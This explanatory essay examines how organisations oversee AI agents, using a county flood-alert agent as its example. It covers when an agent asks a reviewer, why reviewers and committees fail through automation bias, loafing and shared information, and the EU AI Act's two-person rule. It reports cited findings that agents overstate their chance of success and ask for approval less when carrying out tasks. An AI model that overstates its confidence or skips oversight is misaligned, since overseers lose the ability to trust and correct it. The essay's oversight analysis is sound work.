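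Independent information is information that could show the agent to be wrong. In the pilot study, nothing on the system's screen could have revealed the traffic at Hanover, so the pilots had to think of asking air traffic control. The officer likewise needs a source that doesn't pass through the agent, such as a direct feed from the gauges or a telephone line to the dam operator. An explanation written by the agent isn't independent, because it can repeat the agent's mistake convincingly. Zhang and colleagues report that explanations of AI advice have mixed results and can lead even experts to trust the advice blindly.

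A skilled officer knows the river and how this particular agent fails. In earlier experiments with the life-support simulation, people who had seen the aid fail during training checked it more than people who had not. Serious floods are rare, so an officer could work for years without seeing a wrong draft outside training. The county can include wrong drafts in her training and show her afterwards which ones she missed. Warnings are no substitute, since Manzey's students and Zhang's pilots had both received them.

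The officer's power to refuse depends partly on rules, such as whether she must wake the director first, and partly on what the organisation rewards. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. If the county ranks its officers by how fast they clear requests, it rewards them for lowering *d*. An officer who rejects the agent's zones at two in the morning also needs another plan to put in their place. If the county has never prepared one, she may approve a draft she distrusts because the alternative is no alert at all. A paper plan with standard zones for each river height would give her a realistic way to refuse.

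| What the reviewer needs | How the county can check before the wet season | What it means if the answer is no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Time an officer as she checks a full draft properly | She will approve parts of it unread |
| Independent information | Ask which of her sources would still be right if the agent were wrong | She can catch only errors visible in the draft itself |
| Skill | Mix wrong drafts into an exercise and count those she catches | The county doesn't know *d*, or knows that it is low |
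| Power to refuse | Have her reject a draft and follow what happens next | Refusing may be harder or riskier for her than approving |

Sometimes an organisation can't meet these needs. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and a county with one officer on the night shift may have the same problem with a single agent that sends too many requests. The county should then either stop counting her approval as a safeguard and restrict what the agent can do, or ask for her approval only on requests she can give real attention.

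Even a well-equipped officer sees only one night at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which someone reviews many outputs together and changes the system. If the agent underestimates one tributary's level by a few centimetres in every forecast, no single draft will look wrong to the officer. A planner who compares a whole season of forecasts with the gauge records could find the error in an afternoon and have the vendor correct it before the next flood.

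## Choosing a level from stakes, reversibility and time

Asking an officer makes residents wait while she decides, even if she never makes a mistake. Whether the county's agent should ask her depends on how likely a flood is, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and how much harm the wait would add. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a way to weigh these factors.

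Horvitz's example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask her, or open her calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz assigns each option one value if she wants the help and another if she doesn't, weights these values by their probabilities, and picks the option with the highest expected value. A needless question is usually less annoying than a needless appointment, but asking is slower than doing what she wanted. Doing nothing therefore tends to be best below a lower probability threshold, asking between that and an upper threshold, and acting above the upper threshold.

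The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer that she wants it before opening one. If she is in a hurry, failing to help is worse for her, so the program should act at a lower probability.

### Working out the thresholds

The same method works for the county's alert if we use losses instead of values and choose the option with the lowest expected loss. The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units. The loss from a flood is 100 if nobody warned the residents and 10 if somebody did, and the loss from a false evacuation is 4. Asking the officer adds 0.5 for the officer's time when there is no flood and 8 for the delay when there is one. We assume for now that the officer always gives the right answer.

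| Option | Cost if the flood comes | Cost if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait (send nothing) | 100 | 0 |
| Ask the officer | 10 + 8 = 18 | 0.5 |
| Act (send the alert) | 10 | 4 |

If *p* is the probability of a flood, the expected costs are

waiting = 100*p*

asking = 18*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 17.5*p*

acting = 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*.

Waiting and asking have the same expected loss when 100*p* = 0.5 + 17.5*p*, so *p* = 0.5/82.5, or about 0.6%. Asking and acting have the same expected loss when 0.5 + 17.5*p* = 4 + 6*p*, so *p* = 3.5/11.5, or about 30%. Between those two probabilities, the agent should ask. At 20%, for example, the expected loss is 20 for waiting, 5.2 for acting and 4 for asking.

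The lower threshold is small because an unwarned flood is much worse than a telephone call. But if the agent calls the officer every time the forecast reaches 1%, about 99 of every 100 calls will be false alarms, and after that many the officer may stop checking them carefully.

Suppose the reviewer still approves every correct alert but stops only 60% of the false ones. When there is no flood, asking her now costs 0.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.1, so the expected cost of asking is 2.1 + 15.9*p*. The thresholds become 2.1/84.1, or about 2.5%, and 1.9/9.9, or about 19%. The range of probabilities in which asking is best therefore shrinks at both ends, and the agent should decide without her more often, sending no alert when the probability of a flood is below the range and sending one when it is above. If she stops fewer than about 21% of false alerts, asking her is never the best option.

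LookOut also let users set the two thresholds themselves. As Horvitz points out, a threshold chosen directly still implies a view about costs, and the county can calculate what those costs are. Suppose a council member wants the agent to be 90% sure before it sends an alert on its own. With a perfect reviewer and the other costs unchanged, that threshold is right only if a false evacuation has a cost of 72.5, nearly three-quarters that of an unwarned flood. She may disagree with that figure once she sees it.

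### The cost of delay

If delay adds 40 instead of 8, perhaps because the access road is about to flood, the expected cost of asking a perfect reviewer rises to 0.5 + 49.5*p*. The thresholds are then 0.5/50.5, or about 1%, and 3.5/43.5, or about 8%. In general, if delay adds *D* and asking costs *q* when there is no flood,

lower threshold = *q*/(90 − *D* + *q*)

upper threshold = (4 − *q*)/(4 − *q* + *D*).

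The 90 is the loss a warning prevents, and the 4 is the loss from a false evacuation. The table assumes a perfect reviewer, so *q* is 0.5.

| When the flood would arrive | Added cost of delay (*D*) | When the agent should ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tomorrow | 1 | Between about 0.6% and 78% |
| In a few hours | 8 | Between about 0.6% and 30% |
| As the road begins to flood | 40 | Between about 1% and 8% |
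| Within minutes | 80 | Never: it should act above about 4% and wait below that |

The right level of autonomy can therefore change within a day, even when the software and the officer stay the same. A county policy that "the officer approves all alerts" sets a level that suits the afternoon but may be wrong by midnight.

The calculation can also help the county choose between an approval gate and a veto. Suppose the officer misses one message in ten but judges the rest perfectly, and both arrangements delay the alert equally. With a gate, a missed message means no alert, so the expected cost when a flood comes is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 100 = 26.2. With a veto, the alert goes out anyway, and the cost is 18. When there is no flood, the veto's expected cost is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 higher than the gate's because the officer fails to cancel some false alerts. The veto is better if 8.2*p* is greater than 0.4(1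 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 5%. So the county should use the gate from just under 1% to 5%, the veto from there to about 28%, and immediate alerts above that. At 15%, for example, the veto is better because sending an alert the officer hasn't read has a lower expected cost than sending none.

The officer may also have other requests to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent is missing information that it can look for in existing records or request from the person. The paper proves that no rule that ranks the questions by considering each agent separately is always optimal, because answering one question makes the others wait. If each answer adds 8 to the cost of delay, an alert third in the queue has a delay cost of 24, and its upper threshold falls from 30% to about 13%.

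Asking earlier can reduce the delay. In the model, an agent with other useful work can be better off asking sooner, since the person may answer while it works. It can also withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. The county's agent could message the officer when an upstream gauge starts rising, then draft the zones while she calls the dam operator. Wang and colleagues also devised a scheduling rule for when to ask. In simulations where every human answer was correct, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules.

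### What people can undo

Tomašev and colleagues define reversibility as how far people can undo a task's effects. They count a financial trade, a deleted database and an email sent outside the organisation as irreversible, and a drafted email as reversible. These labels are a useful start, but an organisation also needs to know how long it would take to notice a mistake, how long it would take to undo it, and what harm would remain.

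| Mistake | Time to notice | Time to undo | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A text message gives one resident the wrong shelter | Minutes if he replies, otherwise hours | Seconds to send a correction | He may already have driven there |
| The agent deletes a household from the list of people who need help leaving | Possibly not until the next flood | Minutes, if a backup exists | Nothing if the county notices in time, but otherwise a family without a bus |
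| The county evacuates a zone that stays dry | Hours, once the river has peaked | Perhaps a day to bring everyone home | Lost wages, any accidents on the road, and possibly less trust in the next alert |

Deleting the household is the easiest of the three to reverse but could still be the most harmful. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contrasts moving a file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, with deleting it permanently. Moving it to the Trash is reversible only if the user notices the mistake within those 30 days. If the county checks its list once a year, a 30-day backup gives it very little protection.

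Reversibility affects the calculation by lowering the cost of a false action. If the county could recall a false alert fast enough to cut its cost from 4 to 1, the upper threshold would fall from 30% to about 6%, and the agent could act alone far more often. This is a good reason to fund ways to undo mistakes before hiring more reviewers.

A common rule is to require approval for anything irreversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent turn to a person if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. The rule is easy to apply and works well for emails and purchases, which can usually wait an hour.

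Requiring an officer to approve every irreversible action is a bad rule for flood alerts. Nobody can recall an alert, so every alert would wait for the officer, even with the water minutes away. The rule covers only what the agent does, but the county also has to consider what becomes irreversible while the agent waits, since nobody can undo a flood that arrives without warning. Waiting is reversible early in the day, when the county can still send the alert an hour later, but not once the road is under water.

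### Many small actions

An action that is harmless once can be harmful when an agent repeats it thousands of times. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) notes that machines can operate at a scale no human could. Suppose the county lets its agent correct addresses on the list of residents who need help. Each correction is reversible, and a wrong one does 0.01 units of harm on average. The agent makes 2,000 corrections a night and gets 3% wrong, so the expected harm is 2,000 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.6 units a night. After 100 nights, the total is 60 units, more than half the harm of an unwarned flood, even though no single correction would have justified an approval gate.

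Reversing the errors is also slow because a clerk has to find them first. She can fix a wrong address in a minute, but checking all 2,000 of the night's records to find the 60 wrong ones takes her nearly 67 hours at two minutes a record.

An average error rate of 3% doesn't show how the errors are distributed. The agent might get 60 addresses wrong every night, or it might get every address right on 97 nights out of 100 and all 2,000 wrong on the other three because of a software fault. The average number of errors is the same, but if a flood came on one of the bad nights, the whole list would be useless. The county should therefore limit how many records the agent can change before someone checks a sample, as well as what it can do to each record. Similarly, a spending limit on each purchase doesn't cap the total the agent can spend.

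*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has a formula for how many actions to review. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* a measure of how fast errors spread through later actions that nobody reviewed. Then

expected cost per action = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

If errors don't spread, *β* is 0 and the best policy is to review everything when the harm *h* is greater than the review cost *c*, and nothing when it is smaller. If errors do spread, the cost is lowest when the share left unreviewed is *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), as long as that lies between 0 and 1. In the examples in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the best share to leave unreviewed is 78% when the harm is about a third of the review cost, 8% when it is four-fifths, and zero when the harm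 is greater than the review cost.

Leaving every action unreviewed can be a mistake even when the harm from one action is less than the cost of reviewing it, because errors build on one another. However, the formula overstates the benefit of review because it treats every reviewed action as harmless, and real reviewers miss some errors. It also doesn't account for delay.

### Where the probabilities come from

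These thresholds depend on the probabilities being calibrated, meaning that floods follow about 20% of the forecasts that give a 20% chance. If the agent reports 35% when the true figure is 15%, it will send an alert with an expected loss of 4.9, compared with about 3.1 if it had asked.

AI agents are poor at estimating their own chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models from late 2025 attempt 100 programming tasks, then inspect the finished work and estimate the chance that it was right. Their estimates averaged 73%, 77% and 61%, but their actual success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that newer models also overestimated their chances before starting a task, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

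A statistical correction can partly fix this problem. For one of the three models, Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling the estimates almost eliminated the average gap between confidence and success. But that model's estimates barely distinguished good work from bad, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An agent that answers "35%" for every task is perfectly calibrated if it succeeds 35% of the time, but its estimates don't help decide which tasks to ask about.

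A flood forecast is a different kind of estimate because the county can check it against what the river did. Low forecasts are harder to check. To tell whether a forecast of 0.6% is right, the county would need several hundred nights with that forecast, since even an accurate one would mean only about one flood in 165 nights. If its records contain enough serious storms, the county can set the upper threshold with more confidence than the lower one.

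The agent should not set its own thresholds. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) had six small open models choose between acting on their own diagnosis of a simulated robot's failure and asking a person, who was right 80% of the time. If the penalty is 10 units for a wrong repair and 3 for a question, a robot should ask when its diagnosis is less than about 59% likely to be right. That threshold falls to 24% if the penalty for a question is 6, and at 10 the robot should never ask. The models' rates of asking did not respond to a fourfold change in this penalty, and their stated confidence did not predict whether they were correct. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and stated penalties.

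Larger models do respond to some of the features that should matter. Across the ten that Pochampally tested, making an action irreversible lowered the share of trials in which a model chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points. Raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. These figures are rough, because more than half of the scenario pairs also changed something else. But every model stopped to ask less often when it had to carry out a task than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. An agent that gives a sensible answer about when it should ask may therefore not ask when it is carrying out a task.

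### Costs that are hard to compare

The method also requires everyone to accept one scale for weighing drowned residents, lost wages and an officer's lost sleep. Caetano and colleagues write that methods for quantifying AI risk are immature and that organisations have incentives to underestimate it. A county that has already paid for the software, for example, might be inclined to underestimate the harm of false evacuations.

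One way to proceed is to check whether a reasonable change in the numbers would change the decision. With a perfect reviewer and a delay cost of 8, halving the cost of a false evacuation to 2 lowers the upper threshold to about 16%, and doubling it to 8 raises it to about 48%. At a forecast of 10%, the agent should ask in either case, so the council doesn't need to agree on the figure. At 20%, the right choice depends on which figure the council accepts. The elected council should choose that figure, since residents bear the consequences of both mistakes.

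### Errors that are not independent

The county's estimate that the officer stops 60% of false alarms is an average over different kinds of error. If a broken gauge misleads the agent and the officer reads the same gauge, she may stop none of the false alarms it causes. Requiring her approval would then be worse than simply sending the alert, whether or not there is a flood, because the loss would be 4.5 instead of 4 when there is no flood, and the alert would be delayed when there is one.

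Shared information can also make the officer overconfident. Suppose the chance of a flood is 5% before anyone reads the gauge, and the reading is four times as likely before a flood as on an ordinary night. The odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, so the agent reports a probability of about 17%. If the officer has already seen the same reading, the report gives her no new information. If she treats it as separate evidence anyway, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16:19, or about 46%. On the county's original costs, that error moves her from a probability where more checking is worthwhile to one where she should evacuate at once.

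*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect and models its consequences mathematically. If the person and the AI system have mostly different information, the system's advice helps even a person who makes the mistake. With a moderate overlap, only a strong system improves her decisions, and a weak one makes them worse. With a large overlap, she should either decide without the advice or leave the decision to the system, depending on how good it is. The model is theoretical, but its premise has some support. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, the economist Alex Moehring said he had found this bias in people who used AI predictions. He suggested training AI tools to focus on information that people are not already using.

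The officer's telephone line to the dam operator affects how much autonomy the county should give the system, as well as the quality of her review. If she has no source of her own, her review may add so little that the county is really choosing between waiting and acting.

### Sorting decisions without numbers

Few organisations will estimate costs and probabilities for every use of AI. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from the MIT research centre CISR, offers a simpler method based on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies. It sorts decisions by ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer, and by risk, which covers the consequences of a mistake and how hard they are to reverse. Its examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company.

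| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Recommended arrangement | Example at One NZ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate, with a person watching for patterns | Choosing which customers a marketing campaign covers |
| Consequential | Low | High | Automate within strict limits, and people handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | AI generates options, and people judge them | Ideas for advertisements |
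| Strategic | High | High | People lead, and AI supplies analysis | Balancing power use against network reliability |

The matrix separates decisions that a single ranking by risk would group together. Upgrading a plan and balancing the network can both do serious damage, but the company can define a correct upgrade. Its leaders decided that an agent must never give a customer a wrong price, and engineers can build that rule into the software. Nobody can write a similar rule for how much reliability to give up for lower power use.

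The expected-cost method also assumes that the question is unambiguous. The county can put a probability on "The river will pass four metres by midnight" and check it later, but it can't do that for "This is the right long-term plan for the valley". The matrix therefore helps an organisation see where the calculation makes sense. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) proposes a similar scheme based on risk and complexity, and adds a role for AI as an adversary that challenges people's decisions.

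The matrix doesn't take time into account. An evacuation alert is high-risk and, on most nights, ambiguous, so the matrix would have people decide whether to issue it even if the flood was due in ten minutes. The matrix also treats reversibility as part of risk, so a deleted backup and a crashed but recoverable website could get the same risk rating even though they need different safeguards. MIT CISR reports no comparison of results between companies that used the matrix and companies that didn't. The matrix is still a reasonable way to sort fifty agents in an afternoon, and the organisation can then do the arithmetic for the few that matter most.

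### The case for a fixed ceiling

Some researchers think full autonomy should be ruled out regardless of the calculation's result. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. This is narrower than "no human approval", so a county system that sends alerts without waiting for approval but can do nothing else would not qualify.

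They argue that risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people give up control, and that letting an agent write new code removes the last fixed limit on what it can do. As long as developers decide which code an agent can use, they can block dangerous operations in advance, for example by preventing it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create a security breach that no developer foresaw. Like Kaptein and colleagues, they also warn about steps that are harmless on their own but harmful in combination. They cite a 1980 false alarm in which US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

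Mitchell and her co-authors find no clear benefit in full autonomy, though they acknowledge that others see benefits such as correcting for human error. This conclusion is the weakest part of the paper, because they reviewed research, product descriptions and news reports but did not measure harms or benefits at different levels of autonomy. Their own review lists benefits, including efficiency, that can grow with autonomy.

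A common reply is that human involvement sometimes makes results worse. *Humanwashing* (2026) summarises an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them brought gains where the AI was no better than the people. In an experiment on detecting lies, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people advised by a model with 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight and made less effort when it was confident. The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. Showing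 people the AI's prediction in the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

This is strong evidence against putting a person into every decision, but it has little bearing on the case for a ceiling on the system's autonomy. The lie-detection and fact-checking experiments measured accuracy on separate judgements with known answers, and no participant had to stop a system that was doing something its designers hadn't imagined. An organisation can remove reviewers from routine decisions that they make worse and still refuse to let an agent rewrite its own limits.

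Two limits of the expected-cost method justify such a refusal. The method requires a list of outcomes with a cost for each, and nobody can write that list for an agent that can create new ways to act. It also fails when a mistake would be catastrophic. If a false action cost a million units instead of 4, with the other costs unchanged, acting without asking would be best only at a probability above about 99.999%. An organisation would need hundreds of thousands of comparable cases to check whether a system's reported probabilities were that accurate. Those cases don't exist for a missile launch, so the organisation has to require a person's consent, whatever probability the system reports.

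The ceiling is hard to place because Mitchell and colleagues describe full autonomy in two ways. Their text refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top. By the table's definition, a coding agent that writes a short script to rename files is fully autonomous, even if it can't reach anything outside one folder. The text's definition is better because it makes the ceiling depend on what the code can affect. The county could let its agent write code to analyse old gauge records on an isolated computer, but forbid it to run any code of its own that can reach the alert service or change the thresholds.

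## Committees that decide with AI advice

The county's flood committee can spend weeks on a rule that the duty officer may have minutes to apply, and several people can share the work. If members judge separately, they can outvote a member who makes a mistake. They also know different things. A road engineer knows which bridge floods first, and a nurse knows which care home needs ambulances. If the committee records its reasons, someone can later compare them with what happened.

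AI advice can weaken all three advantages. Members who read the same recommendation before forming a view no longer judge separately. If they read the agent's summary instead of the records, the engineer and the nurse may never bring up what only they know. And if the agent drafts the minutes, they may record reasons that no member held.

### Five members and one adviser

Suppose the committee has five members and faces a yes-or-no question, such as whether to evacuate the zone behind the old levee when the river reaches four metres. Each member is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if at least three members are right:

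P(majority right) = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837.

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four members are right. The committee is right about 83.7% of the time, although no member is right more than 70% of the time.

If the committee gets an AI adviser that is right 80% of the time and all five members follow it, the committee is also right 80% of the time, which is worse than before. This mistake is easy to make because following the advice raises each member's own accuracy from 70% to 80%, and only the committee's vote becomes less accurate.

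Members may also follow the advice some of the time. In the table, each member independently adopts the advice in a given share of cases and otherwise uses their own judgement. The adviser's errors are independent of the members' errors.

| How often each member adopts the advice | Majority right when the advice is right | Majority right when the advice is wrong | Majority right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
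| Never | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| 25% of cases | 92.1% | 54.7% | 84.6% |
| 50% of cases | 97.3% | 23.5% | 82.6% |
| 75% of cases | 99.6% | 4.1% | 80.5% |
| Always | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A little deference slightly improves overall accuracy. When members defer half the time, overall accuracy is about one point below where it started, but the committee's chance of overruling wrong advice has dropped from 84% to 24%. A county that tracked only overall accuracy would hardly notice that its committee had become much less likely to overrule the agent's mistakes.

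The committee can do better if its members write down their votes before anyone opens the advice. In a 3–2 split, two votes on each side cancel out, so the majority is right only 70% of the time, no more often than one member alone. The adviser is right 80% of the time, so the committee should follow it. A 4–1 majority is right about 93% of the time and a unanimous vote about 99%, so those votes should stand even if the adviser disagrees. Under this rule,

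P(committee right) = 0.528 + 0.441 × 0.8 ≈ 0.881.

The 0.528 is the chance that at least four members are right, and the 0.441 is the chance of a 3–2 split. The same adviser that lowered the committee's accuracy to 80% now raises it to 88.1%, but only if the early votes count. If members may revise their votes after reading the advice and all of them follow it, accuracy falls back to 80%.

The rule also depends on how accurate the members are. If each were right only 55% of the time, the majority would be right about 59% of the time, and the committee should follow an adviser that is right 80% of the time, even when the members unanimously disagree with it. A committee therefore needs a rough record of both its own accuracy and the agent's before it decides how much weight to give the advice.

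An organisation that can't convene five people can apply the same idea with two reviewers. The first answers before seeing the AI's answer. If the first reviewer and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, the second reviewer decides without seeing either answer. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, this process gives the right answer 82.6% of the time and needs the second reviewer in only 38% of cases.

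### What groups did with the advice

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 people working alone with 92 groups of two or three, all online workers in the United States. Participants read profiles of real criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program that several US states have used. COMPAS was right on 17 of the 30 profiles in the experiment. Groups discussed each case in a chat window and had to agree on an answer.

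| | People alone | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct final answers | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI significantly more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but the difference in accuracy was not significant. Groups rejected 32% of the AI's wrong predictions, while people alone rejected 47%, so groups were a weaker check on the AI. They also rejected fewer of its correct predictions, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. If those rates stayed the same, groups would make fewer errors than individuals whenever the AI was wrong less than about 46% of the time. Following the AI more is therefore not always a fault, but it is one if the county convened the committee to catch the agent's errors.

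The display may have caused part of the difference. Everyone saw the AI's prediction beside the defendant's profile, but groups saw it again in the first message of their chat, which came from a "risk analysis bot". Some groups might have relied on the prediction less if the chat had opened with a question.

In the chat logs, some groups began by agreeing or disagreeing with the advice, and some members cited it to support a view they already held. Others used it as a tiebreaker. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." In the five-member example, following the adviser after a 3–2 vote is right, but only because the members voted privately and the adviser is better than any of them. In the chat groups, members had already seen the advice, so it could influence their opinions and then also settle their disagreement. The AI was right only 57% of the time,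 so using it as a tiebreaker was little better than flipping a coin.

Discussion did have some benefits. People working alone were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on White ones. The gap was 1.8 points for groups. Two other main measures of fairness showed no significant difference. Groups that correctly overruled the AI were more confident in their answer than individuals who did the same.

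Groups whose members weighed race and the seriousness of the charge differently relied on the AI less, but they were no more accurate. This kind of variety is different from expertise. Everyone in these groups knew the same things about the defendants, whereas the county's engineer and nurse each know things that the agent may have missed.

### Why a second person may add little

Adding a second person helps only if she checks the AI's advice herself. People tend to make less effort on a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In a related problem, diffusion of responsibility, each person feels less answerable because others are answerable too.

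*Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students did a simulated flight task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. They had to steer, watch a map and respond to gauges. An automated aid told them when to respond, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

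The students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. If a lone student obeyed 3.25 wrong instructions and a partner caught errors independently, a pair would have obeyed only about 1.8, because both would have to miss the same error. However, the partners weren't in an ideal position to help, because one student made all the responses and the other had multiplication problems to do while watching the screen.

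A parallel NASA study with professional pilots used only two-person crews. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem among them, but the study can't show whether the second pilot helped because no pilots flew alone for comparison.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether loafing explains this kind of result. In two experiments, some participants monitored an automated process alone and others had a partner on the same task. Half the pairs expected only the team's performance to count, while the other half expected feedback on each person's own performance. People in pairs without individual feedback cross-checked the automation less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. When they expected individual feedback, people in pairs monitored about as well as those working alone, and together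 they did better than one person.

That much loafing would cancel out the benefit of an independent partner only if a lone monitor already caught about 89% of failures. If lone monitors caught fewer, either the partners also tended to miss the same failures or the experiments were too small to detect a remaining benefit. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reports a similar result from the same three arrangements, with paired participants more prone to miss unexpected failures.

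Telling people they are accountable may not have the same effect as giving them feedback. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights with opportunities to make automation-related errors, and made some of the pilots more accountable for their performance. The added accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. But that finding came from a later analysis of the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

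For the county, this favours recording each member's private votes over adding a sentence about shared responsibility to the committee's terms of reference. After each flood season, the chair could show each member how often their own votes matched what the river did. The monitoring experiments support individual feedback in general, although their participants watched a process on a screen and did not vote on policy.

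Groups may also shift credit to the AI. In the 2023 experiment on defendants by Chiang and colleagues, people in groups gave the AI more credit for correct answers, and themselves less, than people working alone did. Both assigned blame for wrong answers to the AI and to themselves in much the same way. A committee that credits the AI for its successes may come to trust it more than its record justifies.

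### The two-person rule in the EU's AI Act

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) reprints Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, which covers certain biometric identification systems, such as software that matches a face on a camera to a watchlist. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule will apply when the Act's postponed high-risk duties take effect.

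Requiring two people to confirm a match differs from a majority vote because either person can block it. Suppose each reviewer confirms 30% of false matches and 90% of true ones. If the reviewers judge independently, adding the second reduces the share of false matches that get through from 30% to 9%, but raises the share of true matches rejected from 10% to 19%. The rule makes sense where a false match does much more harm than a missed one, as when the police might arrest the wrong person.

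If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, 30% of false matches still get through, so the organisation pays for a second review that catches no errors. Two reviewers who never speak to each other can also make the same mistakes. Suppose a fifth of the false matches are close look-alikes, which each reviewer confirms 90% of the time, while each confirms only 15% of the others. Each reviewer alone still confirms 30% overall, but both confirm 18%, twice the 9% expected if their errors were independent.

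The word "separately" is therefore the most important one in the rule. The rule doesn't explicitly forbid the second reviewer to see the first one's answer. It also doesn't require the organisation to measure each reviewer's performance, which restored the benefit of a partner in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. And both reviewers know that the software has already declared a match, so the same information influences them both before they start. An organisation could reduce that influence by mixing known false matches into the queue and telling each reviewer how many of them she confirmed.

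The experiments show that the presence of a second person is poor evidence that a second check took place. They don't show that the rule in Article 14(5) will fail. The rule requires two separate confirmations, whereas Skitka's pairs worked side by side and only one member of each pair responded. None of the experiments tested face matching.

The accompanying recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to come from one or more organisations and to include the system's operator. An operator who has just run the search and hopes for a result may be less independent than someone elsewhere who receives only the two photographs. The rule also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception may remove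 the second check where it would be most useful.

Article 14 also requires the supplier of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to stay aware of automation bias. Skitka's experiment gives that approach limited support. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error obeyed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training and 3.31 for those told only that they must verify. Learning about the errors did not reduce the number of events students missed, and a "Verify" prompt on the screen had no effect on either kind of error.

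Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the supplier, although some causes of the bias lie in the organisation that uses the system. A supplier can write a good training module, but it can't stop an office from giving its second reviewer only thirty seconds per match. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the bias is hard to prove in a given case, because often nobody knows what the correct decision would have been.

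### Who writes the papers

Private votes protect members from influence that comes after the vote, but not from the papers that everyone read beforehand. If the agent wrote those papers, it may have shaped all five votes before any member saw a recommendation. Its control over the shortlist also affects a committee as much as a single officer.

Suppose the papers are misleading in one case out of five, perhaps because the summary leaves out an old flood that didn't fit the pattern. Each member is right 20% of the time in those cases and 82.5% of the time in the rest, which still averages 70%. But the majority is now right about 77.9% of the time instead of 83.7%, because the misleading papers make members wrong together. Even a committee of several hundred would be right only about 80% of the time, since it would get nearly every case with misleading papers wrong.

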